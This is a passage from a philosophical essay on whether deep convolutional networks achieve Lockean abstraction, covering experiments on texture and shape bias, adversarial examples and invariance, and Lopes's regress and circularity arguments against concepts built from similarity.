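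On Problem 2, Weiskopf agrees that networks can get from a category to a picture of one of its members, which is a large part of what Berkeley and Hume left unexplained. But Hume's account also needs the word "triangle" to call up the right example at the right time, such as the scalene triangle. That depends on association, which Weiskopf finds missing.

His evidence on combining ideas comes from tests of systems that are now several generations old. In one test, CLIP was more than 92 per cent accurate on single descriptions such as "red cube", but only about 30 per cent accurate when it had to attach the right colours to two objects. It failed on every new case that depended on order, such as "cube behind cylinder". In another test, people judged that only 22.2 per cent of the images DALL-E 2 produced from descriptions of simple relations matched the description. The systems Buckner praised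 therefore did not yet support his claim, but these scores do not measure what later networks can do.

Weiskopf also argues that, whatever the scores, an empiricist who wants to explain human imagination cannot choose the training data freely. Different data may improve the results, but it has to resemble the experience people actually have. The same condition applies to the generation of exemplars. A network that learned to draw chairs from a large, orderly set of chair pictures would show that the task is learnable, but Buckner would still have to show that a child sees enough chairs, from enough sides, to learn it.

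## Relevant and irrelevant differences

To treat an armchair and a bar stool as the same kind of thing, a network has to ignore many differences between them. Training pushes it to ignore differences that do not help it predict the labels, but these may not be the same differences that are irrelevant to being a chair. If every chair in the training photographs stood on floorboards, and nothing else did, a network could label every photograph correctly by responding to the floorboards and ignoring the furniture. Critics argue that trained networks often work this way. If they are right, a network may become tolerant of variation in the way Buckner describes and still abstract the wrong thing.

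Suppose an image gives a network only two numbers, t for surface texture and s for outline. Both are 1 for every cat and −1 for every elephant. The functions f = t, f = s and f = (t + s) ÷ 2 then classify every image correctly, including new ones. Their outputs differ only when texture and outline conflict. For an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin (s = 1, t = −1), they give −1, 1 and 0. R is zero for changes of outline if f = t, and zero for changes of texture if f = s, so each of these two functions is perfectly tolerant of changes in the feature the other depends on. The training images give no reason to prefer either function, because texture and outline always vary together in them.

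Buckner's definition does not favor texture or outline either. In *Deep Learning* he describes nuisance factors as variation that is not "diagnostic of decision success". Fur, like outline, is diagnostic of cats in almost any collection of photographs, so neither texture nor outline is a nuisance by this definition. Achille and Soatto's ideal representation can omit the outline if the texture is enough to determine the answer.

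Researchers call a rule a "shortcut" if it works on data like the training data but fails when the cue it uses no longer appears with the category. Freiesleben's example is a classifier that may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A network that relies on snow will fail on a wolf in a meadow, but one that relies on the typical texture of sweaters has learned something true about sweaters, though a person would not sort clothes that way.

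### Cat outlines and elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made images that combine the outline of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They used Gatys's method for repainting photographs to produce 1,280 of these images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 categories. They included only objects and textures that all four of their networks had classified correctly. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of the 16 categories. The participants were told that no answer was right or wrong.

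The table covers only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Many of the images were hard for people and networks, and both often gave answers that matched neither.

| | Answered by shape | Answered by texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly selected painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images answered by shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the same architecture trained on the original photographs. The texture preference therefore came from the photographs rather than the design of the network.

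Training on repainted photographs also carried over to ordinary ones. The network had the right category among its five best guesses for 82.6 per cent of ordinary photographs, whereas a network trained on ordinary photographs did so for only 16.4 per cent of repainted ones. A network trained on both kinds and then tuned on ordinary photographs was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network (76.7 against 76.1 per cent). Using it as the basis for locating objects in PASCAL VOC 2007 also raised the score from 70.7 to 75.1.

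The shortcut often works on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested networks that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show how the parts of an animal fit together. These networks had the right category among their five best guesses for 70 per cent of ordinary photographs, but for only 10 per cent of repainted ones.

### Scrambled silhouettes

In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with a texture instead of repainting a photograph, and the networks' preference for texture was weaker. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) used images of this kind, such as a teapot with the surface of a golf ball, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. VGG-19's top choice matched the shape for 5 of 40 images and the texture for 4. The network gave the shape a higher probability than the texture for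 14 of the 20 manufactured objects but only 3 of the 20 animals. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, says the networks classified such images by texture, but that claim is stronger than these numbers support.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the network may treat animals and manufactured objects differently because of its training photographs. A sofa can have any upholstery, whereas leopards all have similar fur. If this is right, the network learned to ignore texture for categories whose texture varied in the photographs and to rely on it for categories whose texture did not. For furniture, that is close to what Buckner's account predicts.

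Their other experiments were less favourable to him. VGG-19 had the right label among its five best guesses for 20 of 40 black silhouettes, but for only 2 of 40 outline drawings and 2 of 20 glass figurines, all of which people recognise easily. The researchers suspected that the network was using small stretches of contour. To test this, they altered six silhouettes that it had recognised, either rearranging the parts or keeping the overall shape but giving it a saw-toothed edge.

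| Silhouettes | VGG-19, right label in its top five | People, after one second |
|---|---|---|
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 28% |
| Edge made saw-toothed | 0 of 6 | 92% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that these networks have access to local features of shape but not to global shape. Results for six images from one network are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Rearranging the parts also reduced the probability the network gave to the right label, by an average factor of 2.26. The saw-toothed edge may have acted as a texture too, since the network's guesses for these images often included curly-haired dogs.

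Still, the result fits poorly with the view that a network combines lines into angles and angles into whole figures. If VGG-19 can still find a camel after someone has moved its legs and hump, its late layers must be fairly insensitive to how the parts fit together. Pooling can produce this insensitivity, as it did in the corner unit that responded to two strokes that did not touch.

### Removing one cue at a time

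Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the 2018 finding. They point out that the repainted images took colours and pieces of contour, as well as texture, from the texture source. The texture also covered the background, so it filled more of the image than the shape did. Participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

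They also argue that a conflict between cues measures the wrong thing, because a network can favour texture in a conflict without needing it. In the two-number example, the function f = 2t + s follows the texture whenever texture and outline disagree. But without texture, t is zero, so the function equals s and still gets every answer right.

Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs from 16 categories, and tested 20 people and 12 networks on the results. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a three by three grid of tiles and shuffling them. A six by six grid disrupted local shape as well. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduced texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. The table gives accuracy on the altered photographs as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

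| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| Vision transformer | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

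Shuffling the small tiles impaired the basic ResNet-50 most, although each tile kept its texture. Burgert and colleagues infer that the network relies mainly on local shape and has no inherent texture bias. But the alterations were not equally strong. By their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while the six-by-six shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where tiles meet. Comparing the columns therefore does not show which cue a network relies on most.

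Comparing people and networks on the same alteration is safer. When the filter reduced texture, the basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy and people lost about a fiftieth. So the network depended on texture more than people do, even if "biased towards texture" is the wrong description. The results are also consistent with Baker and colleagues' view that such networks depend heavily on small pieces of contour. People did nearly as well on photographs cut into nine shuffled tiles as on the originals, though they recognised few of the rearranged silhouettes. So people too can recognise objects without the overall arrangement when the pieces contain enough colour and detail.

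The 2018 results apply to networks trained on ImageNet with the methods of that period. Newer training methods more than doubled ResNet-50's score with small tiles without changing its architecture, and CLIP came within about three points of people on all four alterations. Some networks did not follow this trend, including EfficientNet, another convolutional network, which kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy with small tiles. Similar scores on four alterations also do not show that two systems ignore the same differences in general. The strongest evidence on that question comes from a different kind of test.

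### New pictures with the same scores

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, looked for differences that a network ignores. They built a network based on i-RevNet, the network that can be run exactly backwards. Its last layer has as many numbers as the image, but the classifier uses only the first 1,000, which are the scores for the ImageNet categories. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, between those of VGG-19 (28.7) and ResNet-18 (30.4).

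The researchers could combine the scores from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another, then run the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph but received exactly the same probabilities as the first for all 1,000 categories. This worked for almost any content and any set of scores. To check that reversible networks were not a special case, they searched for such pictures in ResNet-152, an ordinary network, and found some with approximately matching scores.

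They trace the problem to the usual training objective. Let y be the category, x the image, z_s the scores and z_n the ignored numbers. Since the network loses nothing,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

where the last term is the information that the ignored numbers add once the scores are known. Suppose cats and elephants are equally common, the scores contain the texture and the ignored numbers contain the outline. Each tells the category perfectly and so carries 1 bit about it, but it is the same bit, so the last term is zero. Training rewards only the information in the scores. Once they contain the whole bit, the network gains nothing by using the outline as well.

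To change this, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the category from the ignored numbers, and trained the main network to make it fail. The main network then has to move every cue to the category into the scores. They tested the method on handwritten digits, adding to each training image a single pixel whose position revealed the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors in training but got 73.8 per cent of digits wrong when the pixel was missing. When the cue was instead a background texture that matched the digit in training and varied at random in testing, it got 87.8 per cent wrong, almost as bad as guessing. The new objective cut the reversible network's error from 57.1 to 34.7 per cent without the pixel, and from 73.7 to 60.0 per cent with random textures, though these errors are still very large for such simple images.

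The pictures with matching scores are less damaging to Buckner than they look. In a reversible network, two different images never produce the same activity across a whole layer. Only the 1,000 scores match, and Buckner leaves the final classifier out of his account of abstraction. On the digits, a classifier trained on the ignored numbers did better than the network's own scores, so those numbers contained usable information about the category. But this defence only shifts the problem to the final classifier, because its scores determine which exemplars the network treats alike.

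### Tiny changes that alter the answer

Networks can also make the opposite mistake and respond to differences that should not matter. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a different answer. In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) reproduces a well-known case in which a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7 per cent confidence, but as a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence after the addition of faint noise. An altered image that misleads one network often misleads others with different designs and training data, so the weakness is not specific to one network.

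Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that the patterns networks respond to can be informative even when they look like meaningless noise to people. As a made-up example, suppose each of 10,000 pixels is 0.02 units brighter than average in photographs of cats and 0.02 units darker in photographs of dogs, while each varies independently by about 1 unit from one picture to the next. A single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the sum over all the pixels averages 200 above the midpoint for cats and 200 below it for dogs, and it varies by only about 100, so its sign identifies the animal correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Darkening every pixel by 0.04 units would turn a cat's pattern into a dog's without visibly changing the picture.

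Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training networks only on adversarial examples. They altered each picture so that an existing network would put it in a wrong category, then labelled it with that category. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled, with cats marked as dogs. Networks trained on them nevertheless classified ordinary photographs well, so the alterations must have contained patterns that are in fact correlated with dogs. When the researchers removed such patterns from a training set, networks trained on it were less accurate on ordinary photographs.

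This weakens the charge that adversarial examples exploit pure nuisance variation, because the patterns carry information about the right answer. Freiesleben accepts that the patterns are reliable but thinks the networks weigh them wrongly. He argues that even if a panda's fur has a texture typical of gibbons, the animal's very different shape should outweigh it. This matters for abstraction because forming a category involves weighing features against each other as well as detecting them.

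Some small changes are relevant, such as a short extra stroke that turns a 1 into a 7. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained to resist every change below a certain size were more likely than ordinary ones to miss small changes that altered the right answer.

### Artefacts of the instrument

In a 2020 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Buckner asked what these invisible patterns are. They may be real properties of animals and objects that people cannot see, or they may be artefacts, meaning products of the way the network processes an image. Scientific instruments also produce artefacts, and Buckner compares the patterns to lens flare in a photograph. The flare comes from sunlight interacting with the lens, not from an object in the scene, but a viewer who knows how lenses work can use it to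 tell where the sun was.

A pattern can be useful for prediction without being a property of the thing photographed, though critics often treat these as the same question. For example, some image-generating networks produce checkerboard patterns that are not properties of the objects shown but are good evidence that a network made the picture. Buckner therefore recommends developing a theory of the artefacts that networks produce, so that scientists can tell which patterns to ignore, which to correct for and which to use.

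An earlier version of the article had the phrase "deeper riddle of induction" in its title, alluding to the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman pointed out that the same past observations fit many generalisations that give different predictions about future cases, and that people project only some of these. Networks raise the riddle again because they project patterns that people do not. Freiesleben notes that Buckner uses such cases to ask what makes a category a natural kind, a grouping that exists in the world regardless of anyone's goals.

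Buckner's proposal distinguishes the possibilities but does not show which patterns are artefacts. If different networks share a pattern, that is some evidence that it is not an artefact of one network's processing. But it could still be an artefact of something the networks have in common, such as strided convolutions, or of the cameras and compression methods used to produce the photographs. This matters a good deal for his account of abstraction, because a network that uses properties of cats has found a way in which cats resemble each other, whereas one that uses artefacts groups cat photographs in its late layers partly by something other than a resemblance between cats.

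### Standards that people do not meet

Buckner also argues that critics hold networks to standards that people don't meet. He calls this bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human performance. His examples from psychology include experiments in which researchers compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing strangers through Plexiglas, then attributed the difference in results to intelligence.

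Some tests of networks have similar faults. Researchers have produced images that look meaningless to people but that networks label with confidence. Zhou and Firestone showed in 2019 that people who must choose from a list of labels can predict a network's label for such images with high accuracy. A standard classifier always has to choose from a list, whereas a person can answer "none of these". Buckner compares the images to an inkblot, which can resemble a duck without appearing to be one. He thinks the networks may be right about what the images resemble and lack only a way to distinguish resembling something from belonging to its category.

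Buckner similarly disputes the criticism that networks need thousands of examples to learn a category while a child needs only one. People see about ten to twelve distinct images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy provides some 6,000 or 7,000 views, and the brain can replay them during sleep. He concludes that the episode could count as tens of thousands of training examples. But all of these are views of one toy, so they would help a child learn to tolerate changes of pose and lighting without showing how much toys of that kind differ from one another.

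The charge of unfair comparison is strongest against the argument that networks have no perceptual knowledge at all because they make strange errors. It is weaker against experiments that treat people and networks alike. Geirhos and colleagues gave both the same 16 options. Burgert and colleagues gave people written category names instead of icons and let them answer "not clear", and people still did far better than the basic ResNet-50 with small tiles.

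One of Geirhos's control experiments does support Buckner in another way. People told to ignore the shapes and report the textures still showed a substantial bias towards shape, the cue they normally use. Their habit of preferring shape suits most everyday purposes, but it would be wrong for some tasks, such as identifying a fabric.

### Abstraction relative to a training set

Networks that rely on texture still classify new photographs of cats that differ in pose, position and background, so the objection does not show that no abstraction takes place. The experiments do undermine the assumption that the differences a network learns to ignore are the ones people would call irrelevant. Abstraction relative to a training set can differ from the human kind, sometimes greatly.

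Burgert and colleagues trained one architecture, ResNet-50, on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial views of land. The networks trained on everyday photographs depended most on local shape, while colour mattered more for the medical images and texture for the aerial views. None of these dependencies is a mistake; a field of wheat, for instance, has no characteristic outline, so texture is a sensible basis for recognising it.

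Buckner's definition can accommodate this, but it has to specify the range of inputs as well as the tasks. Telling chairs from tables is a different problem for ordinary photographs than for a range of inputs that also includes glass chairs, line drawings of chairs and chairs upholstered in fake leopard skin, all of which the everyday category covers. A network trained on ordinary photographs may have solved Problem 1 for the chairs likely to appear in them without having a representation that covers the everyday category. Buckner's main claim survives, since he allows category representations to differ between systems. But he cannot take high accuracy on a standard image collection as evidence that a network has learned to ignore the same things as a child who learns the word "chair".

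Different training data can bring a network closer to people, but these experiments do not show how close an ordinary convolutional network can come. Baker and colleagues suspected that no training would teach such a network to classify by global shape alone. The repainted photographs give a partial answer. A network that could combine information only within patches of 33 by 33 pixels had the right category among its five best guesses for 48.9 per cent of them, against 79.0 per cent for an unrestricted ResNet-50. The unrestricted network must therefore have used relations between more distant parts of the image, but it could have used only a few, such as a head above a pair of legs, rather than the whole outline.

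## Concepts and groupings by similarity

Even if better training data led a network to group photographs of chairs exactly as people do, it might still lack the concept of a chair. Someone who has the concept can see that all but one of the chairs in a room are occupied and infer that only one more guest can sit down. Sorting photographs does not obviously give a system that ability. The philosopher Jesse Lopes (2023) argues in *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?* that grouping things by similarity can never give it, however accurate the grouping.

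Lopes accepts Buckner's claim that max-pooling does the "leaving out" in Locke's theory of abstraction, and infers that deep convolutional networks inherit any flaws in that theory. Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, argued in his *Logical Investigations* that the theory was beyond repair and that philosophers should abandon it.

### The same content twice

The first premise comes from logic. All triangles have three sides; this figure is a triangle; so this figure has three sides. The inference is valid only if "triangle" has the same content both times. If "this figure is a triangle" meant only that the figure resembles a triangle, the conclusion would not follow, because a triangle with one corner cut off resembles a triangle but has four sides. Lopes concludes that a concept must have identical content whenever someone uses it. He also cites Fodor's requirement that concepts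 be public, so that different people can have the same one.

Quine similarly held that a speaker needs "the apparatus of identity and quantification" to refer to objects. This includes "the same", "all", "some", "not", plurals and pronouns. A small child without it can respond to more red or more dog, much as one recognises more water, but cannot think about one dog and ask whether it is the same dog as yesterday's. Quine called what such a child responds to "half-entities". Lopes compares image classifiers to this child, using an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis. A network that recognises pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter has a category of similar pictures but no concept of Jeter as an individual person.

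The other main premise is that a network has groupings by similarity in place of concepts. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a pooling layer as replacing neighbouring outputs with a "summary statistic". Lopes reads this as subtracting the differences between cases and keeping a blend of their similarities. He finds the same idea in Krizhevsky's 2012 network, whose designers suggested comparing two images by the distance between the activity each produces in the last hidden layer, a list of 4,096 numbers. A small distance means the network treats the images as similar, but distance comes in degrees, so it never amounts to sameness.

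### The regress and the circle

Lopes builds two arguments on these premises. The regress argument comes from Husserl, who pointed out that every object belongs to many "circles of similars" and that a theory of abstraction has to explain what distinguishes one circle from another. For example, a red triangle belongs to one circle with a red square and to another with a green triangle. According to the empiricist, someone who sees all three can learn both red and triangle, because the red triangle resembles the red square in one respect and the green triangle in another.

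The argument concerns what fixes these respects. A system that works only with similarities cannot use redness to fix them, because redness is the idea it is supposed to be acquiring. It can use only a further similarity, between this pairing of red triangle with red square and pairings it has encountered before. But those pairings are also alike in many respects, so another similarity would be needed to fix the relevant one, and so on. Husserl thought that only something identical, given in advance, could end this series. Lopes adds that extra layers do not help, since a layer that groups the groupings below it gives only similarities of similarities.

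The circularity argument starts from the premise that concepts have identical content. Empiricists and deep networks build that content out of similarities between individuals. But similarity presupposes identity, because things can only be alike in some respect, and anyone who states that respect is already using the concept. The explanation therefore assumes what it is meant to explain. Husserl made this point about likeness. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued along the same lines in 1992, and in 1998 Fodor made the point about mental content, against Gilbert Harman's proposal to explain concepts by similarity spaces. Fodor stressed that the dependence runs one way, since nobody needs a notion of similar content to understand what identical content is.

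The regress and circularity arguments need different answers. Anything that ends the series of similarities stops the regress, but if the concept of red ends it, the explanation is still circular.

### Snowballs, chalk and the older complaint

Tillas objects to Locke that the mind seems to need the idea of white to pick out chalk and snow for comparison, which is a version of the same circularity. Laurence and Margolis (2012) develop this objection in detail in *Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas*. They ask how the mind, before it has any general ideas, could represent a snowball so that it might abstract white from the experience.

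A mind learning the idea of white from snowballs might represent one as cold, round and white, but then it already has the idea. It might represent one snowball merely as "this" and another as "that", but then it has no reason to group them. It might register each snowball's particular whiteness as a separate item and notice that the two are similar. But any two things are similar in infinitely many ways, a point Laurence and Margolis take from Nelson Goodman. Only "similar with respect to whiteness" would lead to the right idea, and a mind that can represent that can already represent white. Laurence and Margolis conclude that some general representations must be innate, which they offer as the best explanation rather than a proof.

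*Abstraction and the Origin of General Ideas* still defends abstraction, as a computation over an innate "quality space" of very fine-grained general representations. On this view, abstraction explains how people get from these representations to broader ideas, but it can't account for all general ideas.

Tillas tries to answer the complaint without assuming any prior concept. On his account, a first encounter with a dog leaves a stored representation. At the next encounter, the mind searches memory for a match, starting with a strict threshold of similarity and relaxing it in steps until it finds one or classifies the experience as novel. A match directs attention to the parts the person attended to last time, and the new representation goes into the same store. Once a store holds enough examples with enough variety, a further process builds a single representation from the features found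 in a large enough share of them.

No step uses a concept of dog or of similarity. The process compares patterns of brain activity, and it picks out the common features because connections between things that occur together grow stronger, a principle known as Hebbian learning. Tillas argues that the inputs to this process need no concepts either, citing evidence that areas of the visual cortex specialise in edges, colour, form and motion.

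The threshold sets how similar two experiences must be, but not in what respect. A stick of chalk resembles snow in colour and a cigarette in shape. Which match is closer depends on how the visual areas encode colour and shape and how much weight each gets, and the mind has much of that coding before it abstracts anything. So Tillas's answer, like Laurence and Margolis's, relies on built-in sensory dimensions. Laurence and Margolis would call these dimensions general representations, even if they are not yet concepts, so the two sides are closer on this point than their labels suggest.

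Tillas also concedes that the product of his process is not yet a full concept, because a person cannot call it up at will or use it when nothing of the kind is in view. This concession matters for Lopes's argument. He also doubts that network-style learning alone would yield separate concepts. Such learning would predict that branches go with trunks, but he does not see how the resulting idea of a bird could hold information about a penguin.

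### Weights that fix the respect

The regress requires every respect of similarity to depend on an earlier similarity. In a network, the respects depend on weights, and Lopes's example can show how. Four numbers can code each object, one each for red, green, square and triangle, with 1 for a property it has and 0 for one it lacks. The red triangle is (1, 0, 0, 1), the red square (1, 0, 1, 0) and the green triangle (0, 1, 0, 1). The red triangle differs from each of the others in two numbers. Comparing whole codes therefore puts it in two circles of similars at once and gives no way to tell the circles apart, as Husserl complained.

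A unit that computes a weighted sum can tell them apart. A very simple learning rule starts with all the weights at zero, adds the code of every object that should get the answer "yes" and subtracts the code of every object that should get "no". If red things should get "yes", the three objects produce the weights (2, −1, 1, 0). These weights sort all three correctly but give a green square a score of 0, so three objects are too few to determine whether this unit will detect red things or things that are red or square. When the green square is added with the answer "no", the weights become (2, −2, 0, 0) and depend on colour alone. If triangles should get "yes" instead, the same four objects produce (0, 0, −2, 2).

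| Object | Score with "red" as yes | Score with "triangle" as yes |
|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 2 | 2 |
| Red square | 2 | −2 |
| Green triangle | −2 | 2 |
| Green square | −2 | −2 |

Neither set of weights refers to earlier comparisons. The examples shaped the weights, but their influence runs back through a finite number of examples to the starting weights, which were zero here and are more or less random in most real networks. So no regress arises that would count against the idea that a network can come to group things in one respect rather than another.

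The example is simplified because it gives each object a number for red. A photograph similarly has a red intensity for every pixel, but it has no number for triangle. The network has to build that from filters, as it built the vertical bar from pairs of pixels. The process starts from colour intensities and their positions, which work the same way for every object in every image. Laurence and Margolis are therefore right that something general comes before abstraction. This poses little problem for Buckner, because his empiricism allows innate machinery as long as it serves many domains.

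The "yes" and "no" answers are a more serious concession, because they came from someone who could already tell red from green. Networks that learn without labels, such as DINOv2, are therefore a better reply to Lopes.

The circularity argument also conflates describing a similarity with responding to one. A theorist needs a concept to state how two things are alike, but a system can respond to the likeness without stating anything. A sieve, for example, sorts gravel by size without having a concept of size. Husserl's point about what people must be able to say therefore doesn't show that a network must have the concept of red before it can respond to red things in similar ways.

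Lopes's premise about pooling is also weaker than it looks. A max-pooling unit passes on its largest input, without comparing the inputs or subtracting the differences between them. The inputs are comparable because one filter, with the same weights, produced all of them at different positions. If anything in the architecture counts as an identical respect, it is this shared filter. The distances in Krizhevsky's network are a fairer target, though a classifier scores categories with weighted sums and never calculates the distance between two photographs. Those distances matter to Buckner because his definition of abstraction concerns how close exemplars come to one another.

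Lopes's argument does not depend on pooling, as he makes clear in *Natralization without associationist reduction* (2023), a separate reply to the philosopher Jeffrey Yoshimi. Yoshimi had objected that the argument applied only to simple networks in which signals run one way. Lopes answers that it applies to every network that gets its content from data, whether or not the data are labeled or the network has loops. On his view, a symbol either has its content intrinsically or has to acquire it from experience, and acquiring it means abstracting it from similarities.

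### Same content or reliable sorting

If the weights end the regress, a network has at least a stable way of sorting. It is harder to say whether it also has the identical content that Lopes requires, and the answer for a single network differs from the answer for several.

There is more sameness within a single network than Lopes allows. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, so the network applies the same function to every image. Its "chair" output is the same unit for an armchair as for a bar stool. A second system could use that output in both premises of an inference without its meaning changing between them. Degrees of similarity inside the network do not prevent this, just as a thermostat's switch is either on or off although temperature varies continuously.

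The meaning of the output is less definite. After three objects, the output of the unit in the example could still have meant either "red" or "red or square". A fourth object settled the matter because that small world had only two colours and two shapes. Photographs never rule out every alternative. A rule based on the texture of cats and one based on their outline may both fit a whole collection of pictures, and there may be no fact about which gives the meaning of the network's "cat". Two networks trained on the same photographs can also classify a stool with a very low back differently, and nothing inside either network makes one right and the other wrong.

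Lopes makes a related objection to Yoshimi, who, according to Lopes, reduces sameness of content to when theorists would count a machine as being in the same state. Quoting Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, Lopes replies that theorists who give two states the same label are already treating them as the same in content. This is a good objection to anyone who identifies a network's concepts by labelling its units. It is weaker against the point about weights, because a boundary between two regions exists whether or not anyone labels them. But a boundary only sorts things, and some further standard is needed to call the things on one side chairs rather than things that look like chairs in photographs.

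Buckner claims no such standard, since he sets Fregean concepts aside and considers only subjective category representations, which Gauker calls "conceptualizations". Lopes's main conclusion is therefore compatible with the claim it seems to attack. Lopes says that researchers who use "concept" loosely, without trying to explain logical thought, can ignore his arguments.

The disclaimer makes it harder for Buckner to solve his second problem, which was about reasoning. He wants abstraction to help explain how someone gets from particular triangles to truths about all of them. A region of similarity space can contain every triangle without amounting to the thought that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles. To have that thought, a system needs some way to represent "every". Lopes seems to be right on this narrower point, and Buckner comes close to agreeing in his remarks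 about mathematics.

### Go, number and validity

Buckner argues that transformational abstraction applies beyond sensory perception, and his main evidence is the success of AlphaGo. A Go player has about 250 possible moves at each turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and strong players often cannot explain their choices by explicit rules. They talk about the "influence", "connection" and "stability" of a group of stones. These properties are abstract in Buckner's sense because they stay the same under changes such as rotating the board.

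AlphaGo's designers gave it the rules of the game. Buckner does not think this weakens his case, because the rules specify which moves are legal, not which are good. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned its strategies entirely by playing against itself. Its training also answers part of the worry about labels, since nobody marked positions as stable or influential for it.

The case is weaker evidence for convolution and pooling in particular, because tolerance of rotations and reflections has to come from the training or from some other part of the system. Playing well also does not show that the networks have a concept of influence in Lopes's sense. A player can use the word "influence" to argue that one group is worth more than another, or to deny that a group has any influence.

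Number is a harder case for Buckner's account. His definition of abstraction covers it in principle, because the order of counting is a nuisance variable like any other, but he doubts that an unaided convolutional network could learn to ignore every possible rearrangement. He thinks the network might need explicit hypotheses about which rearrangements to check, or "quantificational resources" to describe them all, and he suggests that engineers might have to add components to provide these.

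Counting things in plain view may be less difficult for these networks than Buckner suggests. Suppose a filter gives 1 wherever there is a coin and 0 elsewhere. The maximum over the whole map is 1 whether there is one coin or seven, so max-pooling loses the number. The sum is 7 for seven coins, wherever they are on the map, and the network can compute it without checking the 5,040 orders in which someone could count them. Many networks already sum or average a map as a standard step.

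This gives a coin counter, which is far from having the idea of seven. Someone with that idea can apply it equally to coins, knocks on a door and days of the week, and knows that two sets have the same number of members if those members pair off with none left over. The counter depends on a filter that detects coins. It would need another filter to detect knocks, and something else to represent what the two totals have in common.

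Logical validity is harder still. "All A are B; this is an A; so this is a B" holds whatever A and B stand for, and however many things there are. A network might learn to sort arguments of this form from invalid ones with few errors. But judging an argument valid means judging that it has no exceptions, and no list of examples covers every case. Buckner describes such properties as involving transformation "at a kind of logical limit", and he leaves open whether deep convolutional networks could reach it. He claims to have solved Locke's problem only for what he calls mid-range categories, which include chairs and the patterns of Go.

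### A language of thought

Buckner would add means of quantification to a network so that it could learn about number and validity. Lopes thinks the mind needs quantification for every concept, including that of a chair, so he proposes joining the network to a language of thought, Fodor's name for a system of mental symbols that combine by rules of grammar, as words do.

In Lopes's account of the union, experience brings a network closer to a stable pattern of activity for cat-like things. He compares the pattern to an attractor, a state towards which nearby states of a system move, as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl. When the activity comes close enough, it triggers a symbol for cats in the other system, possibly after a single encounter. Borrowing from Fodor, Lopes says that the mind then "locks" to the property of being a cat. The symbol has a fixed content and can be used in thoughts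 with "all", "not" and "the same". The network itself explains why people judge some cats more typical than others and some things more alike.

Systems of this general kind already exist. AlphaGo combined its networks with a conventional search, although it searched for moves in a game rather than for truths about the world. The proposal also accounts for the example of the guest and the last free chair better than a network alone does, because counting unoccupied chairs requires negation and a way to tell individual objects apart.

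It is much less clear that the proposal escapes Lopes's own arguments. If similar patterns of activity trigger the symbol, one can ask why it is a symbol for cats rather than for whatever produces those patterns. The answer that the mind locks to the property names the result but does little to explain how it comes about. Lopes describes the transition between the two systems as brutely causal. If a brute causal link is enough to give a symbol its content, a critic may ask why such a link could not also give content to an output unit of the network. Lopes can reply that the symbol also has a place in a grammar, but the grammar explains how contents combine, not where they come from.

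One way out is to say that the symbols have their contents innately and experience only triggers them. Fodor once concluded this about nearly every concept expressed by a single word, which, as Tillas points out, makes the concepts of broccoli and carburettor innate. Tillas adds that nativists no longer defend innate concepts on this scale. A more modest hybrid would treat only the logical apparatus ("all", "not", "same" and the rules for combining symbols) as innate and let experience supply the categories. That is close to Buckner's suggestion about added components. It gives up Lopes's claim that nothing learned from similarity could provide the content of a concept, but keeps his claim that a similarity space cannot perform the functions of logic.

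### Functional concept proxies

A third position is that networks have something that serves some of the functions of a concept. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) starts from a much less demanding idea of concepts than Lopes's, because he thinks it uninteresting to exclude networks by definition. He takes concepts to be fairly stable but revisable representations that have some meaning and explain how people and animals succeed at certain tasks.

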